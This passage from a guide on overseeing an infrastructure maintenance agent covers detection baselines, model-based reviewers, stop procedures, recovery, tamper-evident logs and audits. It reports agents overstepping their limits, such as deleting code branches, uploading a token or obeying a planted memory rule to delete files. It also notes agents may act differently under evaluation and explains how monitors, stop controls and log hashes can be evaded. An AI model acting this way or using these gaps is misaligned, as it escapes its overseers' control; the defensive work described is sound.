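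A gradual change in behaviour may be visible only over many jobs, so the company has to keep the baseline from one job to the next. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) says that current agent frameworks don't provide a way to do this. After a change of model or harness version, the old baseline may produce false alarms until the software has collected enough new data. If the agent is already making a mistake while the software collects this data, the new baseline will include the mistake as normal behaviour.

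A volume baseline would not detect the trunk mistake, because the faulty job makes the usual number of changes to the same devices at the same hour. Baselines are more likely to catch the use of a stolen credential or an agent that starts changing many more devices than its job requires.

### A graph of causes and effects

An alarm on one event doesn't show where the problem began or how far it spread. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) introduced Agent-BOM, which traces both with a graph of the agent's parts and actions. BOM stands for "bill of materials", a list of a product's components.

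The graph has two layers. One contains what exists before a job starts, such as the model, its standing instructions, its tools and its long-term memory. The other contains what happens during the job: inputs, goals, reasoning, decisions, actions and results. Links show, for example, that a decision used a note from memory or that an action called a tool. Each item can also have attributes, such as its source, whether that source is trusted and, for an action, whether a user confirmed it.

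An audit rule searches this graph in four steps:

1. Find a suspicious item, such as a tool call that disables a server.
2. Follow the links backwards to find what led to it.
3. Follow the links forwards to find what it affected.
4. Check the attributes against the rule's conditions, for example that the cause was untrusted text and that the action went beyond the task.

Li and colleagues wrote rules for ten categories of risk and tested them on OpenClaw, using four staged attacks that together covered all ten. In one, the attacker sent the agent a command to delete its working folder, disguised as a maintenance rule, and the agent saved it to memory. The agent later retrieved the rule and deleted the folder. The graph linked the deletion to the memory entry and the entry to the attacker's message. The graph also reconstructed the other three attacks.

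Li and colleagues demonstrated the method on attacks they reproduced themselves. The four scenarios include no harmless runs, and they report no detection rate or false alarm rate. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the records, and they caution that missing records produce incomplete paths. To build the graph, they had to add recording code inside OpenClaw, which a company may be unable to do with a vendor's agent.

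The method would also probably miss the trunk mistake. Its rule for tool misuse applies only if untrusted text or abnormal feedback influenced the call, and neither did if the agent simply omitted a word. Li and colleagues do not intend the graph to cover ordinary model errors. The example site could use such a graph to investigate a suspected prompt injection, but it would still need the VLAN check.

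### Model-based reviewers

A model-based reviewer is a second language model that judges whether an agent's action is acceptable. It can apply criteria that are hard to write as rules, such as whether a deletion fits what the user asked for. Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which agents took unwanted initiative, including an agent that deleted remote code branches after misinterpreting an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and one that tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database.

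A reviewer's judgement depends heavily on its input. In one defence that *ORBIT* (2026) tests, a small model receives only the current message or tool call. The model returns a score between 0 and 1, and by default the software blocks the action if the score is 0.5 or above. This reviewer can recognise an obviously destructive command, but it can't tell whether web-07 has a snapshot.

Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive the results of tool calls, according to *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*. Text that someone plants in a file or web page therefore can't reach the classifier through those results. But this also keeps port 12's VLAN list from the classifier. At the example site, fixed software could read the list and give the reviewer only the VLAN numbers, leaving an outsider little opportunity to plant instructions.

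The measured error rates vary enormously with the test:

| Test of Claude Code's classifier | Unwanted actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real use | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic, artificial data leaks | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not part of this test |
| Independent test of borderline cases | 81.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |

Anthropic's figures come from a summary by gu-log (2026). The first of the classifier's two stages would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls on its own. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4% but raised the share of unwanted actions it missed from 6.6% to 17%. The real-use test included only 52 unwanted actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

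Machine Heart argues that the independent result doesn't contradict Anthropic's because the independent test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. An operator should expect both clear cases and close ones like these. Most of the maintenance agent's calls are clearly harmless, but the ticket includes only one of two adjacent targets, sw-17 and sw-18.

Specialised training can help a reviewer stop attacks. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer trained to check each action before it runs. On two sets of tests with planted instructions, the reviewer reduced attackers' average success rate by 77.3% compared with agents that had no reviewer. The agents' average score for useful work fell by 2.8 points.

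Some companies review agents' actions only after they happen. SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations produced moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. That is fewer than one run in 10,000, which is a manageable rate. No real conversation produced an alert of the highest severity. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but the figures can't show how many problems both the monitor and the employees missed.

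### Why reviewers overlook missing steps

Reviewers do much worse when the problem is a step the agent left out. Feng, Zhang and colleagues measured this in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026), using 240 recorded runs of software and command-line tasks. In half of the runs, the agent left out at least one step that safety required, such as deleting a temporary file of customer data. Those runs had an average of 2.83 omissions each. Each reviewer received the task and the whole run, and had to list the missing steps.

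The best of 14 existing models, Claude Opus 4.8, found 49% of the omissions and wrongly reported omissions in 21% of the complete runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same results. Three models designed as safety reviewers each found at most 5.6% of the omissions, probably because their training focuses on forbidden actions.

Omissions were harder to detect in long runs. Feng and colleagues found that five models caught an average of 43% of omissions when the need for the step arose within the last four actions, but only 25% when more than 16 actions had followed. This matters for maintenance work, where the agent takes web-07 out of the pool at the start of a job and has to return it at the end.

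Feng and colleagues then trained a small model on 40,000 artificial examples. It did better than the existing models but found only 57.5% of the omissions, and it had false alarms in 11% of the complete runs. GPT-5.6 Sol helped select the runs, write the labels and score the answers, which may have favoured some models. Two engineers checked the labels, so the main result is probably sound.

For scheduled maintenance, a fixed check is much more reliable than any of these reviewers. The required steps are known before the job starts, so software can check at the end that web-07 is in the pool and its temporary credentials have expired. A reviewer is more useful for unusual jobs, where nobody has listed the required steps.

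### The base rate problem

Even a fairly accurate reviewer can produce mostly false alarms if unwanted actions are rare. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the agent's tool calls is unwanted, and that a reviewer detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls. If the agent makes 2,000 calls a day, one unwanted call occurs every five days on average. The reviewer raises a true alarm every five or six days and about 20 false alarms every day.

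An engineer would therefore read about 111 false alarms for each true one. At ten minutes each, the false alarms would take more than three hours a day. By the end of the first week, few people would still read the alarms carefully, so the effective detection rate would fall below 90%.

The share of alarms that are true is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the share of calls that are unwanted, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. Because *p* is so small, the result depends mostly on *f*:

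| Calls the reviewer checks | False alarm rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 1% | 20 | 0.18 | 0.9% |
| All 2,000 | 0.4% | 8 | 0.18 | 2% |
| All 2,000 | 0.01% | 0.2 | 0.18 | 47% |
| The 120 changes | 1% | 1.2 | 0.18 | 13% |

At a false alarm rate of 0.01%, there is one false alarm every five days, and almost half of all alarms are true. The last row shows a simpler improvement: the reviewer skips the 1,880 calls that only read, and false alarms fall from 20 a day to about one. This assumes that every unwanted action is a change, so fixed rules would have to cover harmful reads, such as opening a credential file.

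The rate of one unwanted call in 10,000 is an assumption. If one call in 1,000 were unwanted, there would be 1.8 true alarms a day, and the share of alarms that are true would rise to 8% at a 1% false alarm rate. The same reviewer therefore has a lower share of true alarms when the agent makes fewer unwanted calls.

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) finds that true and false alarms often have similar scores, so raising the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms would also remove true ones. Another option is to require two reviewers to agree. If each reviewer had a 1% false alarm rate and detected 90% of unwanted actions, and their errors were independent, the pair would have a false alarm rate of 0.01% and detect 81% of unwanted actions. In practice, both may object to the same unfamiliar but harmless job, so false alarms will fall by less.

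The monitoring system should alert the on-call engineer immediately when a fixed check on device state finds a missing VLAN or a deleted backup, because such checks are seldom wrong. The reviewer's less certain alarms can wait in a queue until morning, ordered by how much harm each action could cause.

To support a vendor's claim of a 0.01% false-alarm rate, the company would need about 30,000 harmless calls without a false alarm, or 15 days of the agent's work. This is because a reviewer that produces no false alarms in *n* harmless calls could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level.

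## Stop the agent and restore service

When an alarm goes off at the example site, the responder should stop further changes before looking for the cause. The agent's account still works, and the agent may issue another command within seconds. It may also try to fix what it has broken. After the trunk mistake, it might find that web-07 doesn't answer and reboot it again, or edit a second port. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), warns that an agent can make a situation worse by taking further actions based on its first mistake.

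### The order of response

| Step | At the example site | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Block further changes | The TACACS+ server and gateways refuse every change from `agt-maint-01`, and the directory disables its server login | Takes effect while sessions and credentials are still valid |
| 2. End open sessions | Close its SSH sessions on switches, servers and gateways | An open session can outlast the certificate that started it |
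| 3. Revoke credentials | Cancel its tokens, replace its passwords, and stop the issuer from signing new certificates | Neither the agent nor a thief can log in again |
| 4. Halt queued jobs and sub-agents | Cancel controller jobs, scheduled tasks and the work of `agt-patch-01` | These may run later or under other accounts |
| 5. Preserve evidence | Copy the trace, the agent's memory, the logs and the faulty configuration | Repairs overwrite some of it |
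| 6. Repair | Restore the VLAN list, the server or the data | The agent can no longer undo the repair |

A script prepared in advance can carry out the first four steps. Preserving evidence needn't delay an urgent repair. The 15 virtual machines stay offline until somebody restores port 12's old configuration, but saving the faulty one first takes only seconds.

In October, NIST, the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for agent incidents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these include shutting down the affected agents automatically, pausing similar ones, revoking credentials and keeping rejected tool calls as evidence. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but the steps suit a maintenance agent too. Pausing similar agents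 is easy to forget, but if a faulty tool description caused the trunk mistake, every agent with that description may repeat it.

Revoking a sub-agent's access is harder when the sub-agent also works for another agent. *VERA* (2026) shows that cancelling everything below the stopped agent can interrupt legitimate work, while cancelling only one company's agents can miss sub-agents at other companies. It proposes withdrawing the specific delegation, so that a sub-agent keeps only the access it holds through another valid route.

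### Why stopping the process is not enough

Suppose an engineer kills the harness on ops-02 at 00:43. The model receives no more prompts, but several things may continue:

- The service manager on ops-02 restarts the harness a few seconds later.
- `patch-job` goes on installing packages on web-07.
- The sub-agent works on under its own account.
- The central controller continues a VLAN rollout that the agent submitted earlier.
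- A scheduled task runs an hour later.
- The load balancer accepts the agent's token until 01:30.

Participants in NIST's workshop on AI incidents also said that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can reach many connected services, according to ExecutiveGov.

Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes a more awkward case: a program starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. The engineer has to disable that trigger before stopping the agent. Lu's procedure uses a protected record of everything the agent has started, scheduled or delegated. A separate verifier then checks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. If the record is incomplete, the company may have to interrupt unrelated work to be sure nothing is left. Lu writes about test environments, but a maintenance agent leaves the same kinds of unfinished work.

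Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* how an agent's work can continue even after the operator receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes its token and sees its process exit. If the task placed a message in a remote queue before the cancellation, a remote worker can still act on it.

Zhu and Wang's remedy is a "fence" at each device, which refuses any action based on the old permission, however the action arrives. In their small test suite, an action already scheduled went through in two runs that relied on cancellation and in one that withdrew the permission centrally. In the runs with a fence, the fence refused it. They also count a missing reply from a device as "indeterminate", never as success. If sw-22 doesn't confirm the block, the engineer should assume the agent can still change sw-22.

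The stop buttons in agent software have similar gaps. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks and found a setup in each where a tool's action took effect after the software had reported the run as cancelled. Five of the frameworks can pause for approval before an action, but in all five, a parallel action in the same step went ahead during the pause. Khan used small scripted workflows without a model, so the tests show that these failures can happen, but not how often they do.

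A gate outside the agent blocked every failure Khan had measured and added about one millisecond per write. Such a gate works only if every action passes through it. The TACACS+ server and the load balancer gateway can serve as gates at the example site if the agent has no other route to the devices.

### How many actions fit into the delay

Assume that detection takes 20 seconds, a person needs 300 seconds to decide, and the agent's token then stays valid for another 900 seconds. At one action every five seconds, the number of further actions is

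(20 + 300 + 900) / 5 = 244

| Response | Time until the last possible action | Further actions |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides, and the token expires by itself | 1,220 seconds | 244 |
| A person decides, and devices refuse the token 1 second later | 321 seconds | About 64 |
| An automatic block takes effect 1 second after detection | 21 seconds | About 4 |

The token accounts for 180 of the 244 actions. The delay arises when a load balancer checks the token's signature and expiry time offline, because that check does not show whether somebody has revoked the token. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) notes that a token that a device can check offline is extremely hard to revoke, while an online check slows every request. With 120 changes a day, the example site can easily tolerate the slower requests.

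Short-lived credentials reduce the delay, but a fast agent can still do a lot in a short time. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) therefore proposes also limiting the number of operations. The web-07 job contains six changes, so its credential can be limited to six, however fast the agent works. The limit has to apply to the total across all the agent's credentials, or an agent with several credentials could make more than six changes.

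If each action repeats the trunk mistake on another host's port, the automatic block limits the outage to five hosts and 75 virtual machines, while a five-minute wait would let the mistake reach all 20 hosts. Neither response helps against a single fast deletion. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so an alarm that sounds after 20 seconds would have come 11 seconds after the data was gone. The company has to prevent such actions through permissions or a built-in delay.

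### How fast companies can stop an agent

Published figures mostly describe confidence or detection rather than stopping agents. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* cites a survey by WanAware, which sells monitoring software. About nine in ten of the IT leaders surveyed were confident they could find rogue agents, but only 26% believed they could determine the agents' effects within minutes. The respondents were judging their own abilities, and IT Brew doesn't give the sample size.

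Florian Roth of the security firm Nextron Systems told Help Net Security that an alert can arrive in seconds, but the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour (*ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, 2026). This is an expert's estimate about attacks by outsiders. If the decision took an hour, the number of actions in the example would rise from 244 to 904.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive of the security vendor Mitiga, reports longer delays at AI laboratories. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agent's breach. These are delays in detection and notification. None of the three sources reports a measured time from an alarm to an agent's last action, so a company has to measure its own.

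### When an automatic stop causes harm

Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can cause the outage the stop was meant to prevent. If somebody kills `patch-job` halfway through an installation, web-07 may not start again. If a job stops after taking four of ten web servers out of the pool, the other six have to handle the morning's traffic. Moving a switch's management address to another VLAN may take two commands, and blocking the agent after the first can leave the switch running but unreachable.

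A safe stopping point is a moment at which the job can stop without leaving a service broken. The example site can identify these points in advance:

| State of the web-07 job | Effect of stopping | Response |
|---|---|---|
| web-07 is out of the pool | Less capacity, no outage | Stop, then return web-07 after a health check |
| `patch-job` is running | The server may not restart | Refuse new commands, but let the script finish |
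| Patches are in place, no reboot yet | Some programs still run the old code | Stop, and have an engineer reboot |
| VLAN change awaits confirmation | The switch restores the old list | Stop at once |
| web-07 is back in the pool | None | Stop at once |

The automatic response should normally perform only step 1 of the sequence, refusing new commands, because this lets a running script finish, while closing the script's session may kill it. If the script hasn't finished after three minutes, the system should call an engineer. Some actions, such as a deletion in progress or the use of a stolen credential, justify an immediate interruption. If stopping between two commands would be dangerous, they should run under a timer that reverses both.

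A company can also choose something milder than a full stop. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a range of responses, from slowing an agent down to pausing, isolating or terminating it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests narrowing an agent's permissions where a complete stop would be disruptive. For example, the site could withdraw the agent's access to switches but let it return web-07 to the pool. This is reasonable after a simple mistake, but risky if somebody may have stolen the agent's key. Saul (2026), who heads a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to work out before an incident what they can isolate without breaking production.

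If flagged calls are blocked automatically, a reviewer that wrongly flags 20 calls a day would interrupt maintenance 20 times, so only reliable checks, such as one for a missing VLAN, should trigger the block. The company also needs a rule for when monitoring fails. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* notes that the agencies' shutdown policies cover monitor outages and tampering. At the example site, the agent could finish its current step and then make no further changes until monitoring returns.

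Only named engineers and the monitoring software's account should be able to use the stop control, because an outsider with access to it could halt a job while servers are out of the pool. *The Law of Stop* (2026) warns that an agent may obey a stop command without checking who sent it, and argues that a stop must rest on controls the agent can't alter.

### A separate path for engineers

Engineers need a way to reach the equipment that doesn't depend on the network the agent can change. A console server with a separate internet connection can provide this through the switches' serial ports. Most physical servers also have a small management processor that works when the main operating system doesn't. The example site should connect these processors to separate switches, because the trunk mistake cuts off VLAN 10, the normal management route to hv-03.

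Engineers must also be able to log in during the fault. If the TACACS+ server is a virtual machine on hv-03, the trunk mistake takes it offline, and engineers may be locked out of sw-17. The engineers' emergency account should therefore be local to each device, with its password in a sealed store that the agent cannot access. Every use of that account should raise an alarm.

### Restore configurations, servers and data

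For the trunk mistake, an engineer applies the old list with `switchport trunk allowed vlan 10,20,30,40`. Leaving out "add" is correct here. Restoring only this line avoids undoing other people's recent changes. The engineer then checks that the same 15 virtual machines answer as before, and adds VLAN 210 later through the normal process.

A snapshot can return a damaged virtual machine to its earlier state within minutes, but an engineer should first copy the damaged machine to preserve evidence and any data written since the snapshot. Snapshots usually share storage with the virtual machine, so losing that storage destroys both.

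To restore lost data, the company needs backups that the agent can't reach. The backup system should fetch data from the servers under its own account, and the servers should have no credential for the backup system. At least one copy should be offline or on storage that blocks deletion until a set date. The company also needs older copies, because if an agent corrupts a database and nobody notices for ten days, the last seven daily backups will all contain the damage.

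Restoring two terabytes of data at 200 megabytes a second takes almost three hours, plus the time to check the result. The company can't take back data that the agent sent outside it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking access can't recall information that a recipient already has.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public descriptions of agents and found a clear account of recovery or rollback in only two. It cautions that the systems may have controls their makers haven't described. A buyer should ask the vendor which actions its product can undo.

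### Clean the agent's memory and history

An agent that restarts with its old memory may repeat the unwanted action. Suppose it saved the note "use `switchport trunk allowed vlan 210` for new hosts". Even after engineers restored port 12, the agent would make the same mistake on the next ticket for a new host.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists what a rollback should cover, including the original memory, summaries made from it, search indexes, skills, permissions and cached plans. It advises isolating this material and recording where each item came from before deleting anything, because the clean-up would otherwise destroy the evidence of how the mistake arose.

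The model server's cache of stored calculations may also need clearing. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports that leftover text in the cache experiment described earlier could change decisions even when it wasn't a command. Text that named a recipient changed 7 of 21 decisions, compared with 10 of 21 for an explicit instruction. Three of the seven models were never affected, and an instruction to distrust rejected content did not solve the problem. A company that runs its own model server should therefore start a new session with a rebuilt cache. Caches that reuse only text present in the current request don't have this flaw.

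A clean agent can still fail if its tool description or instructions are wrong. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which blind retries repeated the same underlying errors. Before restarting the agent, engineers should correct the cause and replay the incident on a test switch to confirm that the new control catches it. The US agencies' practices also include checking that monitoring, logging, network restrictions and the shutdown mechanism all work. Engineers should then give the agent new credentials and start it with one low-risk job.

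If the company decides not to restart the agent, it needs to do more than revoke the agent's identity. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that a revoked identity may keep its registration and trust relationships, which somebody could later reactivate.

### Run a drill

A drill shows whether these steps work and how long they take. The example site could run one each quarter with a spare switch, a test virtual machine and a test principal that has the same kinds of access as `agt-maint-01`. Before the drill starts, an engineer opens an SSH session under that principal, obtains a load balancer token, queues a controller job, starts a sub-agent and schedules a task for 30 minutes later. A script then edits the description of a spare port every five seconds, and the engineer removes a VLAN from another port to trigger the alarm. The on-call engineer knows that drills happen but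 not when.

| Measure | How to record it | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Detection time | From the VLAN's removal to the alarm | 20 seconds |
| Blocking time | From the alarm to the last change a device accepted | 1 second if automatic |
| Further actions | Port edits in the switch's log after the VLAN's removal | 4 or fewer |
| Surviving access | Sessions, tokens, jobs and sub-agents that still work after the stop | None |
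| Credential replacement | Time until every old credential fails on every device | 15 minutes |
| Service recovery | Time until the test machine answers again | 10 minutes |
| Data recovery | Time to restore a test file from the isolated backup, and the age of the copy | 1 hour, under 24 hours old |
| Evidence | Share of the script's edits that engineers can find in the saved records | 100% |

The team should take the times from device records, because the harness may report a cancellation before the last action takes effect. The team should wait at least 30 minutes before declaring success, so that the scheduled task has time to run.

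Later drills can remove something the responders rely on, such as the normal management network, the monitoring software or the engineer who wrote the stop script. A readiness questionnaire from the SANS Institute asks whether a company has rehearsed two or more serious incidents in the same week. For the example site, the second incident could be a real network fault that starts while the agent is blocked, so engineers have to do the agent's maintenance work by hand.

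## Audit the agent and the monitoring

An audit checks the approvals, permissions and alarms over the months between drills, which measure how quickly the company can stop its agent. The agent's operators shouldn't do the audit, because they wrote the rules and may overlook the gaps in them. At the example site, an internal auditor could spend a few days on this each quarter.

For any change, the auditor needs answers to five questions:

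| Question | Evidence for the VLAN change on port 12 |
|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | The account in sw-17's log, and the inventory entry for that date |
| For whom? | The requester and approver in ticket CHG-4821 |
| Under which permission and approval? | The TACACS+ rule in force at 00:42, and the text that M. Osei approved |
| With what effect? | Port 12's VLAN list before and after |
| Is the record complete? | Message counters, and a match between the device records and the agent trace |

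An audit is only as reliable as the records it uses. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares an operator's own log to an aircraft crew's logbook. The crew may be honest and careful, but investigators have more reason to trust the flight recorder because the manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. A company can get some of the same protection by making its log tamper-evident and storing it where neither the agent nor its operators can change it.

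### How a tamper-evident log works

A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. Changing one character produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash. In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the record before it.

Suppose the log contains three records from the night of the trunk mistake. The hashes below are invented and have only four characters, while SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64.

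| Record | Content | Hash of the previous record | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00:42:12, select port 12 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 00:42:16, `switchport trunk allowed vlan 210` | 7c1e | b904 |
| 3 | 00:43:05, enable web-07 | b904 | 2fd8 |

The software computes each record's own hash from its content and the previous hash together. An edit then breaks the chain as follows:

1. Someone inserts the word "add" into record 2 to hide the mistake.
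2. The auditor's software recomputes the hash of record 2 and gets e35a instead of b904.
3. Record 3 still contains b904, so the software reports a break between records 2 and 3.

A careful forger would also replace b904 with e35a in record 3, which changes that record's hash from 2fd8 to, say, 91c7. In a longer log, the forger would have to recompute the hash of every later record too, but a computer can do this in seconds. The chain would then be consistent but contain a false record. *aiAuthZ* (2026) notes that only a copy of the latest hash in an outside store can expose a complete rewrite. If the site saved 2fd8 to such a store at 00:45, the forged chain would not match it.

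Deleting record 3 is even easier, because records 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. In a short test, *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) detected edits but not deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. The company should save the number of records along with the latest hash. If it does this every hour, a forger can still alter the records made since the last save. At a steady 2,000 tool calls a day, that is about 83 records at most and 42 on average.

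### What hashing cannot show

A hash chain protects the records it contains but can't reveal an event that nobody logged. If a thief uses the agent's password directly on sw-22, the harness's chain stays intact but doesn't include the change. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) explicitly excludes completeness from its system's goals. To find a missing event, the auditor has to compare the chain with the devices' own records.

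A hash chain also preserves false statements. If faulty software writes "approved by M. Osei" when she approved nothing, the hash only proves that nobody has changed the statement since. An attacker who takes over the harness can add any number of false records, although the saved hashes still protect the records made before the takeover. Shah and Kathrotia leave two further problems open. An attacker may steer the agent onto a route that nobody logs, or flood the harness with events.

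### The tests of Agent Flight Recorder and AEGIS

Agent Flight Recorder is a prototype that records the command the agent proposed, the checks and approvals, the command that ran, and its effects. It chains these records and combines every 100 in a Merkle tree by hashing the records in pairs, then hashing pairs of those hashes, until one hash represents the whole batch. It then links each batch to the previous one and publishes the resulting hash on a public blockchain, which the company can't edit. An auditor can use about seven other hashes to confirm that a record belongs to a batch, without reading the other 99 records.

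Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with an artificial log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two:

| Tampering | Detected with a hash chain | With batches too | With batches and a blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete a record | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swap two records | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Give someone a different version of the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

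The chain alone missed changes to the final record because no later record contained its hash. It also couldn't detect a second version of the log, since each version was internally consistent. There were no false alarms.

These results follow almost directly from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as intended. They also depend on where the evidence is stored because, according to the paper, detecting records cut from the end after a break-in requires a copy on another machine.

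Recording took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes of storage per event, or about a megabyte a day at the example site. Publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost an estimated $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The example site would pay about $17 a year on the cheaper network. However, a batch of 100 events would take 72 minutes to fill, and the blockchain wouldn't protect its records until then. The site probably doesn't need a blockchain, because Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain and write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. They recommend a blockchain for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral record-keeper.

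The paper's search test may be more useful to an auditor. In an artificial incident, a text search for one safety check returned 79 matches, of which one was correct, while a search by field returned only the correct one. The test compared the system with a plain text log rather than an established audit product, so the advantage will often be smaller in practice.

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a system that intercepts tool calls before they run. It allows each call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, then adds a signed record of the decision to a hash chain. In tests, it blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. All six were database queries with an "or" condition. The system typically delayed a call by 8.3 milliseconds.

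None of the three tests in Yuan and colleagues' paper covered tampering with the log, though the log's design is standard and should detect edits. The 48 attacks used known techniques, such as commands hidden in a database query. The trunk mistake involves none of these, so the example site would need its own policy requiring the word "add". AEGIS also can't block calls that bypass it.

*Auditable Agents* examines AEGIS as a source of audit evidence. AEGIS records each call's tool, arguments, output, time and policy decision, and distinguishes blocked calls from pending and approved ones. The records identify the agent that made the call but not the full chain of people and agents who delegated the work. An auditor would need the ticket and the delegation records to find out who the agent was acting for.

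### Keep the log out of the agent's reach

According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. Linux can mark a file as append-only, which blocks edits by ordinary programs, but a program with root access can remove the mark.

Like the servers, the harness should therefore send its records straight to a collector on another machine, through an account that can add records but can't change or delete them. The collector then copies them to write-once storage, which prevents deletion until a set date. The agent's operators shouldn't administer this storage, since they may have a mistake to hide. The Australian Signals Directorate likewise advises companies to isolate agents from the logs, give them no write access, and hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

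Write-once storage can conflict with a duty to erase personal data. One solution is to encrypt the text of each record and destroy the key when the retention period ends. In a related method from *aiAuthZ*, software clears the encrypted text but keeps its hash, so an auditor can still verify the chain. In Agent Flight Recorder, the company would have to destroy the key for the whole batch, because anyone with that key can recreate the keys for individual records. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that whether this satisfies EU data protection law depends on the circumstances.

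### An audit of the example site

The agent makes about 10,800 changes in 90 days. The auditor begins by checking the hash chain against the saved hashes and record counts. She then takes the records directly from the collector and draws the samples herself, because operators who choose the sample can leave out the awkward cases. The rest of the audit has four parts:

1. Draw 25 changes at random from the agent trace. For each, find the ticket, the approval, the permission in force and the device record, and check that the effect matches the approval.
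2. Draw 25 changes at random from the device records, whatever the account. Trace each back to an approval and to either a tool call or a person.
3. Compare the permissions the agent has with the ones it used.
4. Plant 25 harmless violations and count how many the monitoring detects.

The second sample is necessary because the first can't include a change that the harness never recorded. Software already reconciles these records every day, but it may have a fault. For example, it might accept any valid ticket number without checking that the ticket names the right switch. Tracing 50 changes by hand can reveal such a fault.

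A random sample contains few of the riskiest changes. If six of the 120 daily changes need an engineer's individual decision, a sample of 25 will include about one of them on average and has a 28% chance of including none. The auditor should sample these changes separately.

The comparison of permissions might produce a list like this:

| Permission of `agt-maint-01` | Use in 90 days | Finding |
|---|---|---|
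| Run `patch-job` on all 300 virtual machines | 900 times, on 297 machines | The other three are the log collector, the TACACS+ server and the backup server; remove the permission there |
| Add a VLAN to any trunk port | 214 times, on 31 switches | Check whether the agent needs access to the other 17 |
| Load a configuration file on sw-09 | Never | A temporary exception that should have expired; remove it |

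For the planted violations, a script uses a test principal and spare equipment. It could commit five violations on five occasions each, at different hours and on different models of device:

- remove a VLAN from a spare trunk port
- make a permitted change without a ticket
- delete a snapshot created for the test
- open a decoy file that looks like a credential
- leave a test server out of its pool when a job ends

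The devices should refuse some of these actions, so the auditor needs temporary exceptions for the test principal. Otherwise she would be testing the permissions rather than the alarms. One manager has to know about the tests in case somebody starts an emergency response, but the on-call engineers shouldn't know when to expect them. A violation counts as detected only if someone reads the right alarm within the target time.

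The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. This doesn't affect the planted violations, because a script commits them. An auditor who also wants to test whether the agent follows planted instructions should make the test job look like an ordinary ticket.

### What 25 tests without a miss prove

Suppose the monitoring detects all 25 violations. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of 25 detections in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁵. This chance falls to 5% when

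*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 11.3%

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the monitoring misses at most about 11% of such violations. The test is good evidence that the monitoring doesn't miss half of them, but it doesn't rule out a miss rate of 11%.

| Tests without a miss | Upper 95% bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the monitoring misses one of the 25, the bound rises to about 18%. Automating the tests makes the larger numbers practical, since 299 tests a year is about six a week.

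By the same calculation, if all 25 sampled changes have an approval, up to 11% of the 10,800 changes (about 1,200) could still lack one. The sample is therefore a check on the daily reconciliation and can't replace it.

The bound also covers only violations like the ones in the test. Removing a VLAN from the same port 25 times gives almost no evidence of whether the company would notice a stolen credential. With five tests of each type, the bound for any single type is about 45%. Changing the model, harness or alarm rules can make the result out of date, so the auditor should repeat the affected tests after each change.

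### The Five Eyes guidance as a yardstick

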